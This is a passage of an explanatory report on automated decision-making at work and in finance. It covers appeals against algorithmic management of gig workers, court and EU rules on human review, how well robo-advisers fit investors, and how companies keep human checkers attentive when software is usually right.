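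Cheon and Erickson interviewed no managers, and they recruited workers from forums where people often go because they are struggling with their rates. The interviews are good evidence that managers respond in both ways and that workers feel dependent on their managers. But the interviews can't show how often managers clear a record, or whether they really favour the workers they like.

### Control that is hard to interpret

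In *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues (2025) surveyed 464 gig workers in India who delivered food or parcels or drove passengers. The workers rated how well their platform supported them through training, fair pay and feedback, and whether they felt that they and the platform had lasting obligations to each other. They also rated how tightly software controlled their work, how well they performed and how they felt. The researchers then estimated how strongly support was linked to performance through that sense of mutual obligation at different levels of control.

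| Level of software control | Strength of the link between support and performance |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of workers | 0.088 |
| Middle half | 0.041 |
| Highest quarter | 0.092 |

Arunkumar and colleagues call the weak spot at moderate control a "murky middle". They think moderate control restricts workers without making the rules clear enough to follow, whereas strict control can work if people understand the rules and can appeal. This is still a hypothesis, because the survey measured how strong the control was, not how clear. Platforms with moderate control might also attract different workers or train them differently. If the hypothesis is right, it is a good argument for giving workers explanations and a way to appeal.

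The dip also depends on the method, since it disappeared when the researchers used a simpler, linear model to adjust for workers' backgrounds. "Low" control is relative, because scores ran only from about 2.5 to 4.25 on a five-point scale. Workers also judged their own performance.

Workers who were treated supportively reported better wellbeing, and this link was about equally strong at every level of control. Strict control could still harm wellbeing. A survey taken once can show which answers go together, but not whether easier appeals improve people's work or health. Testing that would require making appeals easier for some workers and not for others.

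### Control at work and health

In 1979, long before automated managers, the sociologist Robert Karasek proposed that demanding work does most harm to people who have little say in how they do it. Mika Kivimäki and colleagues tested this in 2012 with data on about 197,000 people from 13 European studies. People with high demands and low control had a 23% higher risk of coronary heart disease than other workers. The researchers followed people over time, so illness is less likely to have led them into these jobs, but those who hold them may differ from other workers in ways the data missed.

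Amazon's warehouses closely fit Karasek's description, since workers have a target rate and a screen that shows how they are doing against it. But the research concerns everyday control over tasks and pace, while workers can appeal only after a decision has been made. A picker who wins every appeal still has to work at the speed the software sets. Changing the target, or letting workers choose the order of their tasks, might therefore do more for their health than a better appeals form.

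There is little research on who should have control when AI enters a workplace. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on AI and workplace design. Stress, wellbeing and related outcomes came up in 87 of them, but only 14 had direct evidence on who holds decision authority. Espinal Maya also argues that firms invest too little in designing work around people, partly because they don't pay for all the harm to workers' health.

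### The employers' case

Employers have good reasons to let software make these decisions. A passenger who reports a dangerous driver needs the platform to act within minutes, and a human reviewer may not be free until the morning. Software also applies the same rule to everyone. The OECD lists greater consistency and objectivity among the possible benefits. The managers in its survey said the tools let them decide faster and with more information.

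The warehouse interviews give this argument some unintended support. If a manager clears the records of people he likes, human review brings back the favouritism that software was supposed to remove. Suppose a conveyor breaks down and the software warns 100 workers for being idle. Their managers clear 80 of them, mostly the ones they know well. Only 20 wrong warnings remain, but those 20 workers can now fairly complain of unequal treatment. If the company gave the software data on breakdowns, the software could clear all 100 workers without anyone having to ask.

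In the OECD's survey, US managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to think the tools had no effect on it or increased it.

Employers also worry that workers who know the exact rules will exploit them, and the tricks in Amazon's warehouses show that some do. But secrecy hasn't prevented this, because workers learned the rules from one another online. The cost of reviews is a stronger objection. If a review takes $25 of staff time, the company would do better to look for patterns in the complaints and correct errors in bulk than to review each disputed $4 deduction.

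Consulting workers before the software is introduced could prevent some disputes. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which workers, managers and works council representatives discussed the design of a new technology. They agreed on one they thought would improve jobs and keep the productivity gains. However, they were judging a design they had not yet worked with, and Milanez calls for larger studies in more industries and countries.

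### How a court tested human review

An employer can offer human review that changes nothing. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether Uber's review was real. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers had gone to court in 2020 with the help of a British union. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the case depended on whether software alone had made the decisions. Uber said specialist staff in Kraków had reviewed them, and a lower court accepted this in 2021.

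The appeal court concluded that the human role in closing drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. Uber's reviewers may have had formal control, but the company couldn't show that they had used it. It hadn't shown what qualifications they had or how much they knew about the cases, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts.

In a parallel case against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, the lower court had found that software deducted money from drivers' pay with no human involved. The appeal court also required Ola to explain how it used fraud scores and earnings profiles, which could affect the rides it offered drivers.

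The test is useful because it depends on what reviewers know and do, and because the company has to produce the evidence. A driver has no way to find out what happened in an office in Kraków. The drivers still had to wait more than two years for the ruling.

Complaining to a regulator can spare workers legal fees, but it can take years. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, reports that a French human rights group complained about Uber in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, and in August 2026 it fined the company almost €825 million. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had deactivated drivers without properly informing them or giving them adequate human review. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*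 (2026) reports that Uber will appeal. A fine this large gives other platforms a strong reason to improve their reviews, but it does not repay the drivers' lost earnings.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 to give clearer rights to the roughly 43 million people in the EU who work through apps. Its rules on algorithms cover self-employed couriers as well as employees. They would make nearly every step of challenging the suspension easier for the suspended courier.

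Only a human could decide to suspend her. She would get written reasons by the day the suspension took effect, and could discuss them with a contact person with the training and authority to do the job. If she asked for a review, the platform would have to send a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision had violated her rights, the platform would have to correct it promptly or, if that was impossible, compensate her. In the example above, if the reply came after two weeks (ten working days) and she got no back pay, the appeal would be worth $350.

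The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems, give them the authority to override decisions, and protect them from punishment for doing so. At least every two years, platforms must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how automated decisions affect workers. They must also consult these representatives before changing their systems and provide a private channel for workers to talk to one another, which makes it easier to discover shared losses, such as 5,000 people each losing $4. The directive protects workers who use their rights from dismissal and other retaliation.

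A directive generally gives people rights against a private company only after their country has written it into national law. The deadline for doing so was 2 December 2026, and most countries missed it. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three that had adopted the necessary laws: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*, put the final number at four. The fourth was apparently Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

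About half of the remaining countries were debating legislation, while eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. In September the German states, through the upper house of parliament, asked the federal government to present a bill soon, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a whistleblower directive. For now, a suspended courier in Berlin must rely mainly on the GDPR.

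The directive doesn't cover the cashier or the warehouse worker, because neither works through a digital labour platform. The OECD notes an active debate in Europe about whether rules on algorithmic management should extend to other workplaces.

### How to tell whether workers can afford to contest

Appeal and reversal rates can mislead, though they are the obvious figures to collect. Suppose two platforms each suspend 1,000 couriers, 100 of them wrongly, and their reviewers decide every appeal correctly. One platform makes it easy to appeal and the other makes it hard.

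| | Easy to appeal | Hard to appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals by wrongly suspended couriers | 90 | 30 |
| Appeals by other couriers | 210 | 10 |
| Appeal rate | 30% | 4% |
| Reversal rate | 30% | 75% |
| Couriers who stay wrongly suspended | 10 | 70 |

The second platform leaves seven times as many people wrongly suspended as the first, but it could present its low appeal rate as a sign that couriers are satisfied and its high reversal rate as a sign that its reviewers are fair. A regulator could detect the difference by having independent reviewers check a random sample of suspensions that nobody appealed. They would find errors in about 1% of cases at the first platform and 7% at the second.

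Platforms should measure delay from the day a courier loses work, not the day she files an appeal, and should count her lost earnings too. They should also include people who gave up. Otherwise a platform could lower its average delay by making the appeal form so long that only simple cases get through.

Retaliation is the hardest to measure, because couriers can't see the orders an app doesn't offer them. Researchers could invite a random group of couriers to query small errors in their pay, then compare the number and value of orders they and the other couriers receive over the next few months. If the invited group gets fewer or less valuable orders, contesting carries a penalty, whether or not anyone at the company intended it. The trial would also show how many couriers query their pay when invited to, and so how many errors had gone unchallenged.

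## How well automated financial advice fits the investor

Unlike a courier, who can't choose the software that manages her, a saver chooses her robo-adviser and can leave it. This freedom protects her only if she can tell whether the portfolio suits her. People who would leave decisions to whichever of the two decides better think the adviser's errors are small compared with those savers make alone. People who want her to keep an override expect larger errors and expect her to notice them. People who favour limits set in advance doubt that she will notice them.

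How badly automated advice fits an investor, and how likely she is to notice, depend on the cause of the mismatch. The adviser may have measured her preferences badly. It may tailor its advice too coarsely, by offering only a handful of standard portfolios or ignoring her flat. Or the provider may earn more from a portfolio that suits her less. She knows about the flat and can look up how many portfolios there are, but she is unlikely to find out what the provider earns from each.

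### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

*Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) describes how Wealthfront, one of the first US robo-advisers, measures risk tolerance. Clients answer questions about how they would react to a large loss in a falling market, and whether they care more about making gains or avoiding losses, or care about both equally. Wealthfront combines the answers with facts such as years to retirement to produce a risk score.

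The software then needs a rule that turns the score into a portfolio. Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, cite a review of over 200 robo-advisers, which found that a large majority use mean-variance analysis. This method picks the portfolio with the highest value of

expected return − θ × variance of the return,

where θ measures how much the client dislikes risk.

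Suppose shares earn an average of 5 percentage points a year more than a safe account, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The best percentage to hold in shares is then 62.5% divided by θ, the client's dislike of risk. A client with a θ of 1 should hold 62.5% in shares, but if the questionnaire measures her θ as 0.8, the software gives her 78%. Underestimating her dislike of risk by a fifth therefore moves almost 16% of her savings from the safe account into shares.

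Errors of that size are plausible. Alsabah and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which each investor filled in six standard questionnaires, and the investor's six scores agreed poorly. They also cite evidence that people accept more risk in hypothetical choices than in real ones, so a question about an imagined crash may overstate a client's tolerance for risk.

### Learning from what clients choose

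Alsabah and colleagues propose an adviser that learns from the portfolios its client picks. If she puts 62.5% in shares, the formula above implies a θ of 1. In each period of their model, the adviser either invests according to its current estimate of θ or asks her to choose the portfolio herself, which takes effort. She also makes mistakes, perhaps because she is tired or anxious. But in the model she is right on average, so the adviser can learn more from several choices than from one.

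In the saver's model, a simplified case, the saver first chooses a portfolio a few times, with an effort of 2 each time. The adviser then uses the average of her choices for eight later decisions. Relying on a single choice gives an expected loss of 4 per decision, and averaging several divides that loss by the number of choices.

| Choices she makes first | Her effort | Loss on the eight later decisions | Total |
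|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 32 | 34 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 8 | 16 | 4 | 20 |

The investor does best here by making four of the eight decisions herself. If she made all eight, she would lose 32 through mistakes, even if choosing took no effort. Alsabah and colleagues fit their model to data on US business cycles and get a similar result, in which the robo-adviser serves the investor better than she serves herself, even when choosing takes her no effort, because it smooths out her mistakes.

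This works only if the mistakes cancel out. If she always chooses too cautiously, asking her a hundred times would confirm the wrong estimate, unless the adviser's designers knew about the bias and corrected for it. The adviser in the model also knows from the start how markets behave and how large its client's mistakes tend to be, while a real provider has to estimate both. The adviser takes longest to learn about clients who choose inconsistently, and they may be the ones who most need help.

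### How often to ask

Preferences and circumstances change, so an adviser has to ask clients about them again from time to time. Capponi and colleagues show that asking too often can make the adviser's estimate of a client's preferences worse, because recent market returns sway people's answers. A client may overstate her willingness to take risks after a good month and understate it after a bad one. With a longer gap between questions, the good and bad months average out and affect her answer less, but the adviser's information becomes more out of date.

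With invented numbers, the average loss from asking every *T* months might be

0.1 × *T* + 3.6 ÷ *T*.

The total loss has two parts, one from old information and one from answers swayed by the market. It is 3.7 if the adviser asks the client every month, 2.55 if it asks every two years, and 1.2 if it asks every six months, which is the best gap. If the market swayed her answers so much that the second part were four times as large, the best gap would be a year. If her life changed four times as fast, it would be three months. Capponi and colleagues prove that, in general, the best gap is longer for clients whom the market sways more and shorter for those whose lives change quickly.

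They see support for this in the practice of Wealthfront, which allowed one change of risk score a month and encouraged anyone who attempted more than three in a year to find another investment manager. That may have stopped some clients from selling in a panic, but it also made it harder for a client who had lost her job and then found another to adjust her score. A provider that charges a percentage of the money it manages has its own reasons to discourage clients from moving to cash, though this rule discouraged changes toward more risk as well as less.

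An adviser could also ignore what its client says. In a recession, most people want fewer shares, yet the expected reward for holding them tends to be higher then. Capponi and colleagues measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, which divides a portfolio's return above that of a safe asset by the portfolio's volatility. They find that cutting the percentage in shares during a recession lowers the ratio by more than an equal increase would raise it, and they suggest keeping the percentage constant as a good compromise. But wanting fewer shares in a recession isn't always a bias, since someone whose employer may close has good reason to take less risk. The adviser can't learn about her employer from market data alone.

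### Describing preferences or showing them

Clients can now tell a language model in their own words what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested how well this works in an experiment with 267 Americans. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. The researchers gave the choices to one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the instructions to another. Each copy then predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs.

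The agent given past choices was right 74% of the time, and the agent given written instructions was right 71% of the time. The difference is statistically significant but small, less than half a question out of 13. More strikingly, agents given just two past choices did as well as those given the written instructions. People seem to have trouble putting their preferences into writing, since agents did about as well with instructions written by an AI as with the choices themselves.

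People differed widely around these averages. The agent that used their choices did better for about half of them, the agent that used their instructions did better for a quarter, and the two did equally well for the rest. When Ellis and Huang asked people which agent they wanted to decide for them, people picked the better one no more often than they would have by chance.

A written description is more useful for pension advice than for choosing lotteries, because a saver can mention changes that her past choices couldn't reflect, such as having since inherited a flat. An adviser given both her choices and her description might do better than one given only one of them, though the main comparison tested them separately. It would also need a way to settle conflicts between the two. When choices and instructions pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions more often than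 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did, so the saver's portfolio could depend on which model her provider uses.

### What standard portfolios leave out

An adviser that offers only a few portfolios can't match every client exactly, even if it measures risk tolerance perfectly, but this is a fairly minor problem. Suppose clients' ideal percentages in shares are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the provider offers five portfolios, with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% in shares. Every client can then get within 10 points of their ideal, and the average loss in the saver's model is 1.33. Offering ten portfolios would cut that to 0.33. A typical measurement error of 10 points causes a loss of 4, so a provider with five portfolios should improve its questionnaire before adding more portfolios.

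What the adviser leaves out altogether matters more. Feng and colleagues note that most robo-advisers consider only a client's portfolio, not the rest of her finances, such as her estate. They could therefore treat her as poorer than she is. If her flat and her pension are worth $300,000 each and 60% of the pension is in shares, those shares are only 30% of what she owns.

Some tools barely use the client's preferences. A portfolio tool at an Indian brokerage let investors set the risk or return they wanted, but they did so in less than 5% of cases. In the rest, it gave them the mix of stocks with the highest estimated Sharpe ratio, whatever their age or plans.

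Human advisers don't set a high standard for comparison. Feng and colleagues cite research on Canadian households which found that an adviser's own habits explained more of the differences between clients' portfolios than the clients' risk tolerance, age or time horizon did. Clients paid about 2.5% a year, roughly 1.5 percentage points more than for comparable funds that adjust automatically with the investor's age.

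### Who gained, and how much control they kept

Four studies followed real investors who started using automated advice. Each found gains, mostly for people who had been investing badly or not at all.

D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied the Indian tool, which proposed a new mix of stocks and placed all the trades if the investor approved them with one click. Investors who had held few stocks ended up with more stocks, less volatility and better returns. In their 2018 working paper, D'Acunto and colleagues report that people who had held only one or two stocks roughly doubled the number. Those who had held more than ten traded more afterwards but on average earned no more. To check that the tool caused these changes, the researchers compared clients who answered a promotional call from the brokerage and tried the tool with clients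 who were called on the same days but didn't answer, and the results held.

Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, studied people who had managed their own money before joining a large US service. The service moved them into index funds, cut their fees and reduced their preference for American shares, and their Sharpe ratios rose. In a 2020 draft, Rossi and Utkus attributed the improvement mainly to lower risk. They also described the service as a hybrid of software and human advisers.

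Another large US robo-adviser cut the minimum amount it required to open an account. Reher and Sokolinski (2024), in *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, found that this led more middle-class investors to join, but not more poor people. They estimate a moderate welfare gain for the middle class, mostly from features that people can't easily replicate themselves, such as adjusting a portfolio to several aspects of a client's life as she ages. Middle-aged investors gained three times as much as millennials. The estimate depends on a model's assumptions about what investors want, so it is not a fully independent test of whether the portfolios suited them.

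The best evidence on leaving investors in control comes from *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2026). In August 2017, a French asset manager added a robo-adviser to its employee savings plans. After investors completed a questionnaire, the robo-adviser proposed a portfolio, and it emailed them whenever their holdings drifted too far from the target. They could accept or ignore each proposal. Bianchi and Brière compared over 14,000 people who subscribed with others who started the process but declined.

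Subscribers raised the percentage they held in shares by 3 points, from an average of 22%, and their returns rose by about 2.6 percentage points a year after fees. Nearly half of the increase came from rebalancing more promptly after subscribing. The long-run gain is probably smaller, because the study covers less than four years after the launch. When Bianchi and Brière assume that the expected reward for holding shares stays constant over time, they estimate that expected returns rose by only 0.5 to 1 point. Brière works for Amundi, whose savings plans supplied the data.

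| Study | What the client controlled | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|
| D’Acunto and colleagues | Approved all trades, with one click | Investors who had held few stocks |
| Rossi and Utkus | Handed over the running of the portfolio | Investors with poorly diversified portfolios |
| Reher and Sokolinski | Handed over the running of the portfolio | Middle-aged members of the middle class |
| Bianchi and Brière | Approved the first portfolio and each rebalancing | Investors with small portfolios and low returns |

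Subscribers to the French plans lost little on average by keeping control. Bianchi and Brière calculated what they would have earned if the software had rebalanced automatically after every alert. The paper puts the average loss at 0.025 percentage points a year in one place and 0.054 in another, or about €9 to €19 a year on the average balance of €34,811. But the 5% of investors who lost most by keeping control gave up at least 2.9 points a year, and some investors did better than the software would have done.

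Investors rebalanced after 44% of alerts, and when they did, they followed the software's proposal about 85% of the time. In the falling markets of late 2018 and early 2020, they acted on only 22.5% of alerts. Rebalancing in a falling market usually means buying shares just after losing money on them. Investors who ignored the alerts may have panicked, or they may have learned that they disliked losses more than they had indicated in the questionnaire. In the second case, the target itself was wrong for them.

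All four studies compare investors with their own past habits or with people who didn't use the service. They show that automated advice beats holding two stocks or never rebalancing, but they don't measure how closely it matches what each person wants. Someone who moves from two stocks to a broad fund will probably be better off even if she has 20 percentage points too much in stocks. This evidence supports letting the adviser decide for people who would otherwise do badly, but it is less informative about the saver, whose portfolio is already diversified.

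The French data give some sign that the remaining disagreement can be large. Of about 190,000 people who had started the process by November 2018, only one in thirteen subscribed. Among those who declined, 21% had a percentage in shares within 15 points of the software's recommendation, so most stayed further away than that. Some will have disliked the recommendation, while others may have objected to the fee or not got round to subscribing.

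### What people do with advice they can reject

A poor recommendation would do little harm if people could recognise it and turn it down. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a recommendation ends up in people's portfolios. In spring 2024 they asked 400 South Korean employees, all of whom had to invest their own workplace pensions, to divide an imaginary pension among eleven products. The employees then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answer. They received a bonus that depended on how their chosen portfolio performed in a simulation.

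Participants did not receive personalized recommendations. Half saw an aggressive portfolio from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, with 30% in a single very risky product. The others saw a cautious portfolio from GPT-4o, spread over ten products. Both models used the same table. The aggressive portfolio's expected return was 3.1 percentage points higher, and its volatility was 6.3 points higher.

About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. If one model recommended 70% in shares and another 40%, people who happened to get the first would hold about 11 percentage points more in shares on average. The recommendation people saw clearly affected how much risk they took, but had no detectable effect on their Sharpe ratios. A short explanation of the recommendation made no clear difference either.

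Most people followed the recommendation partway. About 81% changed their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, on average covering about half the distance. Moving partway can be sensible when the quality of the advice is unknown. If the saver's own choice and the adviser's each have an expected loss of 4, and their errors are unrelated, a portfolio halfway between the two has an expected loss of 2. But moving partway also meant that the right to refuse only partly protected people from a recommended portfolio that had nothing to do with them.

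Participants also misjudged how their own portfolios compared with the recommendation. About 27% believed that their original portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk than the one the AI recommended, but this was true for only 3% of participants, or 6% if the products tend to move together. Those who were wrong about this changed their portfolios as much as everyone else, but the advice had less influence on the direction of their changes. Choi and colleagues asked about these beliefs after the final choice, so some people may have been justifying what they had just done.

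The models are now more than two years old, and newer ones may give more consistent advice than GPT-4o. When the researchers asked GPT-4o the same question 100 times, it produced its most common portfolio only 16 times. People's habit of following advice partway is less likely to have changed.

Customers may also respond to who delivers the advice. Working with one of Germany's largest savings banks, Yang, Bauer and colleagues built a model that recommended whether to invest in particular personal loans (*My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, 2025; published in *Management Science* in 2026). The bank's advisers saw the model's recommendations and had the final say. They changed the recommendations considerably, but the average quality stayed the same.

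The researchers then invited customers visiting a branch to invest money that the study provided. After a first decision, each customer saw advice from the AI alone, from an adviser working with the AI, or from the same pairing labelled simply as a human adviser. Customers followed the advice more closely when a person had been involved, especially for riskier loans, and earned more as a result. Mentioning the AI in the label made no significant difference. A further online experiment suggested that customers found the joint advice more reassuring but didn't think it was more accurate.

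This result is mixed for people who want to keep a human in the process. The human adviser didn't improve the advice but did get customers to use it, which helped them because the advice was good. Yang and colleagues say the effect works "for better or worse", and customers would presumably follow a friendly adviser's recommendation just as readily if it served the bank.

### Whether people can see a mismatch

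People may not check whether automated advice suits them if they assume that the AI would choose as they would. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), participants made choices about risk, waiting for money, sharing and strategy, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user in the same situations. They earned a bonus if their predictions were close.

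In every situation, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Individuals also expected the AI to choose as they had, whether cautiously or boldly, though everyone was predicting the same AI. People with more experience of AI were no more accurate. People projected their own tastes onto other people about as strongly, but predicted other people's choices more accurately.

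He and colleagues treat these as separate errors and work out how each affects people deciding whether to delegate. In terms of the saver's model, suppose she sees only half of any mismatch and would lose 6 by deciding alone. If the adviser's portfolio is 6 steps from the one she wants, it looks 3 steps away to her, an apparent loss of 9, so she decides for herself and loses 6. If it is 4 steps away, it looks 2 steps away, an apparent loss of 4, so she delegates and actually loses 16.

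A better adviser can therefore leave the investor worse off. When the software's advice improves from 6 steps off to 4, she starts to trust it before it is accurate enough. The same is true for people with unusual tastes. If the adviser suits the average client perfectly, someone whose tastes are 6 steps from the average notices the mismatch and stays away, while someone 4 steps from the average signs up and loses more.

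Personal advice should reduce the mismatch, and He and colleagues expect that newer models may behave more as people imagine. But they think people will keep projecting their own preferences onto the AI for longer, because this didn't depend on what the AI chose. An annual message telling the saver "we are assuming that you will retire at 65 and own no property" would help her more than a general invitation to review her settings, because she could see at once that both assumptions were wrong.

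### When a mismatch earns the provider money

Such a message wouldn't help with a mismatch that the provider doesn't want to reveal. In June 2022 the SEC announced a settlement with three subsidiaries of Charles Schwab, a large US broker, over the robo-adviser Schwab Intelligent Portfolios. The service charged no advisory fee. It kept about 6% to 30% of each client's portfolio in cash, which a Schwab bank lent out at a higher interest rate than it paid the clients.

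According to the SEC, Schwab told clients from 2015 to 2018 that it used a disciplined method to set the amount of cash in their portfolios, even though its own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave them with lower returns for the same amount of risk. Schwab agreed to pay a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in profits and interest, a total of $187 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

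If a client's other investments earned 4 percentage points more than her cash, keeping 15% of a $100,000 account in cash would cost her $600 a year, the same as a 0.6% fee. She could have worked this out, since every statement showed the cash. But cash is a normal part of a careful portfolio, so she had no reason to suspect that the amount suited Schwab better than it suited her. A right to override would therefore have done little for her, but a cap on cash set by someone who understood how Schwab made its money would have protected her.

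Feng and colleagues list other ways a provider can profit from its clients' portfolios, including payments for sending trades to particular firms, fees from lending out clients' shares, and questionnaires designed to sell premium services. Clients would find most of these harder to spot than a large cash holding.

Advisers built on language models could steer investors more persuasively. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, a 2026 experiment by Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, people set up a savings plan and chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index and differed only in fees, so one option was worse. The University of Bayreuth (2026) reports that biased AI recommendations could mislead even people who would have chosen well on their own. Herweg concludes that telling customers they are dealing with an AI isn't enough, and that providers should have to keep its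 advice in line with customers' interests and let others audit it. The experiment was online and used virtual funds, but the choice was also much easier than most real ones.

### What the rules require

In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 requires robo-advisers, like human investment advisers, to act in the client's best interest. In guidance from 2017, the SEC told them to consider whether their questionnaires gather enough information to support suitable advice, and whether their software deals with contradictory answers. An adviser with a conflict of interest must either remove it or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

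Disclosure suits clients who can judge what they read. In 2023 the SEC proposed a stricter rule that would have required brokers and advisers using predictive software to eliminate or neutralise conflicts that put their own interests ahead of investors'. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025, leaving the older duties in place. Under those duties, Schwab's main failing was what it told clients about the cash. A provider that explained the same arrangement clearly would have a much stronger defence.

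The United Kingdom also applies the same standard to software and people. A firm that makes a personal recommendation or manages a portfolio must find out about the client's knowledge, finances and aims, and check that the recommendation or portfolio is suitable. Since July 2023 the Consumer Duty, a set of rules from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm and charging a reasonable price for what the customer gets. A firm can't meet this duty through disclosure alone, so a provider in Schwab's position must do more under the British rules than under the American ones.

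The main British change of 2026 is a new service called targeted support. The FCA published the rules in December 2025, with a start date of April 2026. An authorised firm can now sort customers into groups with similar circumstances and suggest something suitable for the group, without assessing each person in full. For example, it might suggest a diversified fund to people who have held large sums in cash for years. The firm must make clear that the suggestion isn't individual advice.

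Targeted support is deliberately only roughly tailored, on the theory that a rough suggestion is better than none for the many people who never pay for advice. The studies of robo-advisers provide some evidence for that theory, since the largest gains went to people who had been doing badly on their own. Targeted support is less useful to someone like the saver, who already has a sensible portfolio and differs from other 52-year-olds in ways that matter, and she would have to recognise for herself that the suggestion was designed for people in a different position.

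## Can people take back decisions they have handed over?

Handing over a decision is much less risky if people can take it back. A saver who dislikes a robo-adviser after a year could return to choosing her own portfolio, and a supermarket chain could let its managers draw up rosters again. If so, a company can use whichever of the person or the adviser decides better today, and switch if that changes. The opposing view is that relying on an adviser makes it steadily harder to do without one, so the override cost rises with use.

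The saver's model kept her own error fixed. Suppose instead that after ten years without choosing a portfolio, her typical miss grows from 10 percentage points to 15, which raises her expected loss from 4 to 9. With an override cost of 5, delegating then costs her 7.02 instead of 5.40, because her corrections are worse and she makes fewer of them. Deciding alone would cost her 11 instead of 6. She is worse off, but delegating now beats deciding alone by about 4 instead of 0.6, so by this comparison she has less reason to stop delegating.

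### Staying alert when the software is usually right

People may stop paying attention long before they lose any skill. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, explain how attention depends on who has the final say. They adapt Aghion and Tirole's model by adding an AI that finds the company's best option with a known probability and without effort. A manager can also search for good options, but with effort. If he has the final say, he picks his own favourite when his search succeeds and otherwise accepts the AI's suggestion. If the AI has the final say, his search matters only when the AI has found nothing.

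In this example, with invented numbers, the company values its own favourite roster at 100 and the manager's favourite at 80. The manager values the company's favourite half as much as his own.

| How often the AI succeeds | Manager decides: his success rate | Value to the company | AI decides: his success rate | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 80.0 | – | – |
| 50% | 75% | 72.5 | 50% | 70.0 |
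| 80% | 60% | 80.0 | 20% | 83.2 |
| 90% | 55% | 84.5 | 10% | 90.8 |

A mediocre AI leaves this company worse off than no AI, because the manager searches less. If the AI succeeds half the time, the company should let the manager decide. He will choose the roster he likes best, but having the final say gives him a reason to search. If the AI succeeds 90% of the time, the company should let it decide, and the manager will then rarely find anything. Returning the decision to him later would raise his success rate only to 55%, because he could still rely on the AI.

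Athey and colleagues conclude that a company that needs its managers' effort might do better with an AI that is less reliable than the best available, or even with one whose suggestions the managers dislike. The managers in their model respond only to incentives, but real managers may also check things because of habit or pride.

A company can pay people to stay alert, but this gets more expensive as the software improves. Suppose checking an order line takes the shop manager effort worth 20 cents, and he spots every error in the lines he checks. If one line in 20 is wrong, he will check them all for a reward of $4 per error caught, but the reward must rise to $200 per error if only one line in 1,000 is wrong.

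| Lines that are wrong | Reward that makes checking worthwhile | Cost per line if the company pays for caught errors | Cost per line if it pays for correct lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4 | $0.20 | $4 |
| 1% | $20 | $0.20 | $20 |
| 0.1% | $200 | $0.20 | $200 |

If the company can see which errors he caught, its cost per line stays the same, but it gets fewer corrections for the money. With the best software, checking is worthwhile only if an error costs the company more than $200. If the company knows only whether each final order was right, it has to pay for every correct line, including the 999 in 1,000 that the software got right without him.

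The business professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, their work implies that a company may rationally delay adopting a better AI, accept its occasional failures, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. The Initiative recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know when to look closely.

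Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that any payment based only on the accuracy of the final results must grow without limit as the software's error rate, *p*, approaches zero. A fixed payment per correct answer has to rise at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More complex schemes may slow the increase, but they can't keep the payment below a fixed limit.

Their solution is to plant errors. If the supermarket chain plants them in 2% of the order lines and pays the manager $10 for each one he corrects, checking a line earns him 20 cents on average, however good the software is. With 300 lines a week, the chain plants six errors and pays at most $60. Since it knows the right figures, it can correct any he misses before the order goes out.

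This works only if the manager can't tell planted errors from real ones. The chain could reuse the software's past mistakes, which look natural but may run out. It could also alter the software's suggestions, which is easier but may produce errors the software would never make.

Another option is to stop asking people to check decisions that the software is likely to get right. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way. But people who see only the uncertain cases get no practice at ordinary ones, which they would need to handle if they took the whole job back.

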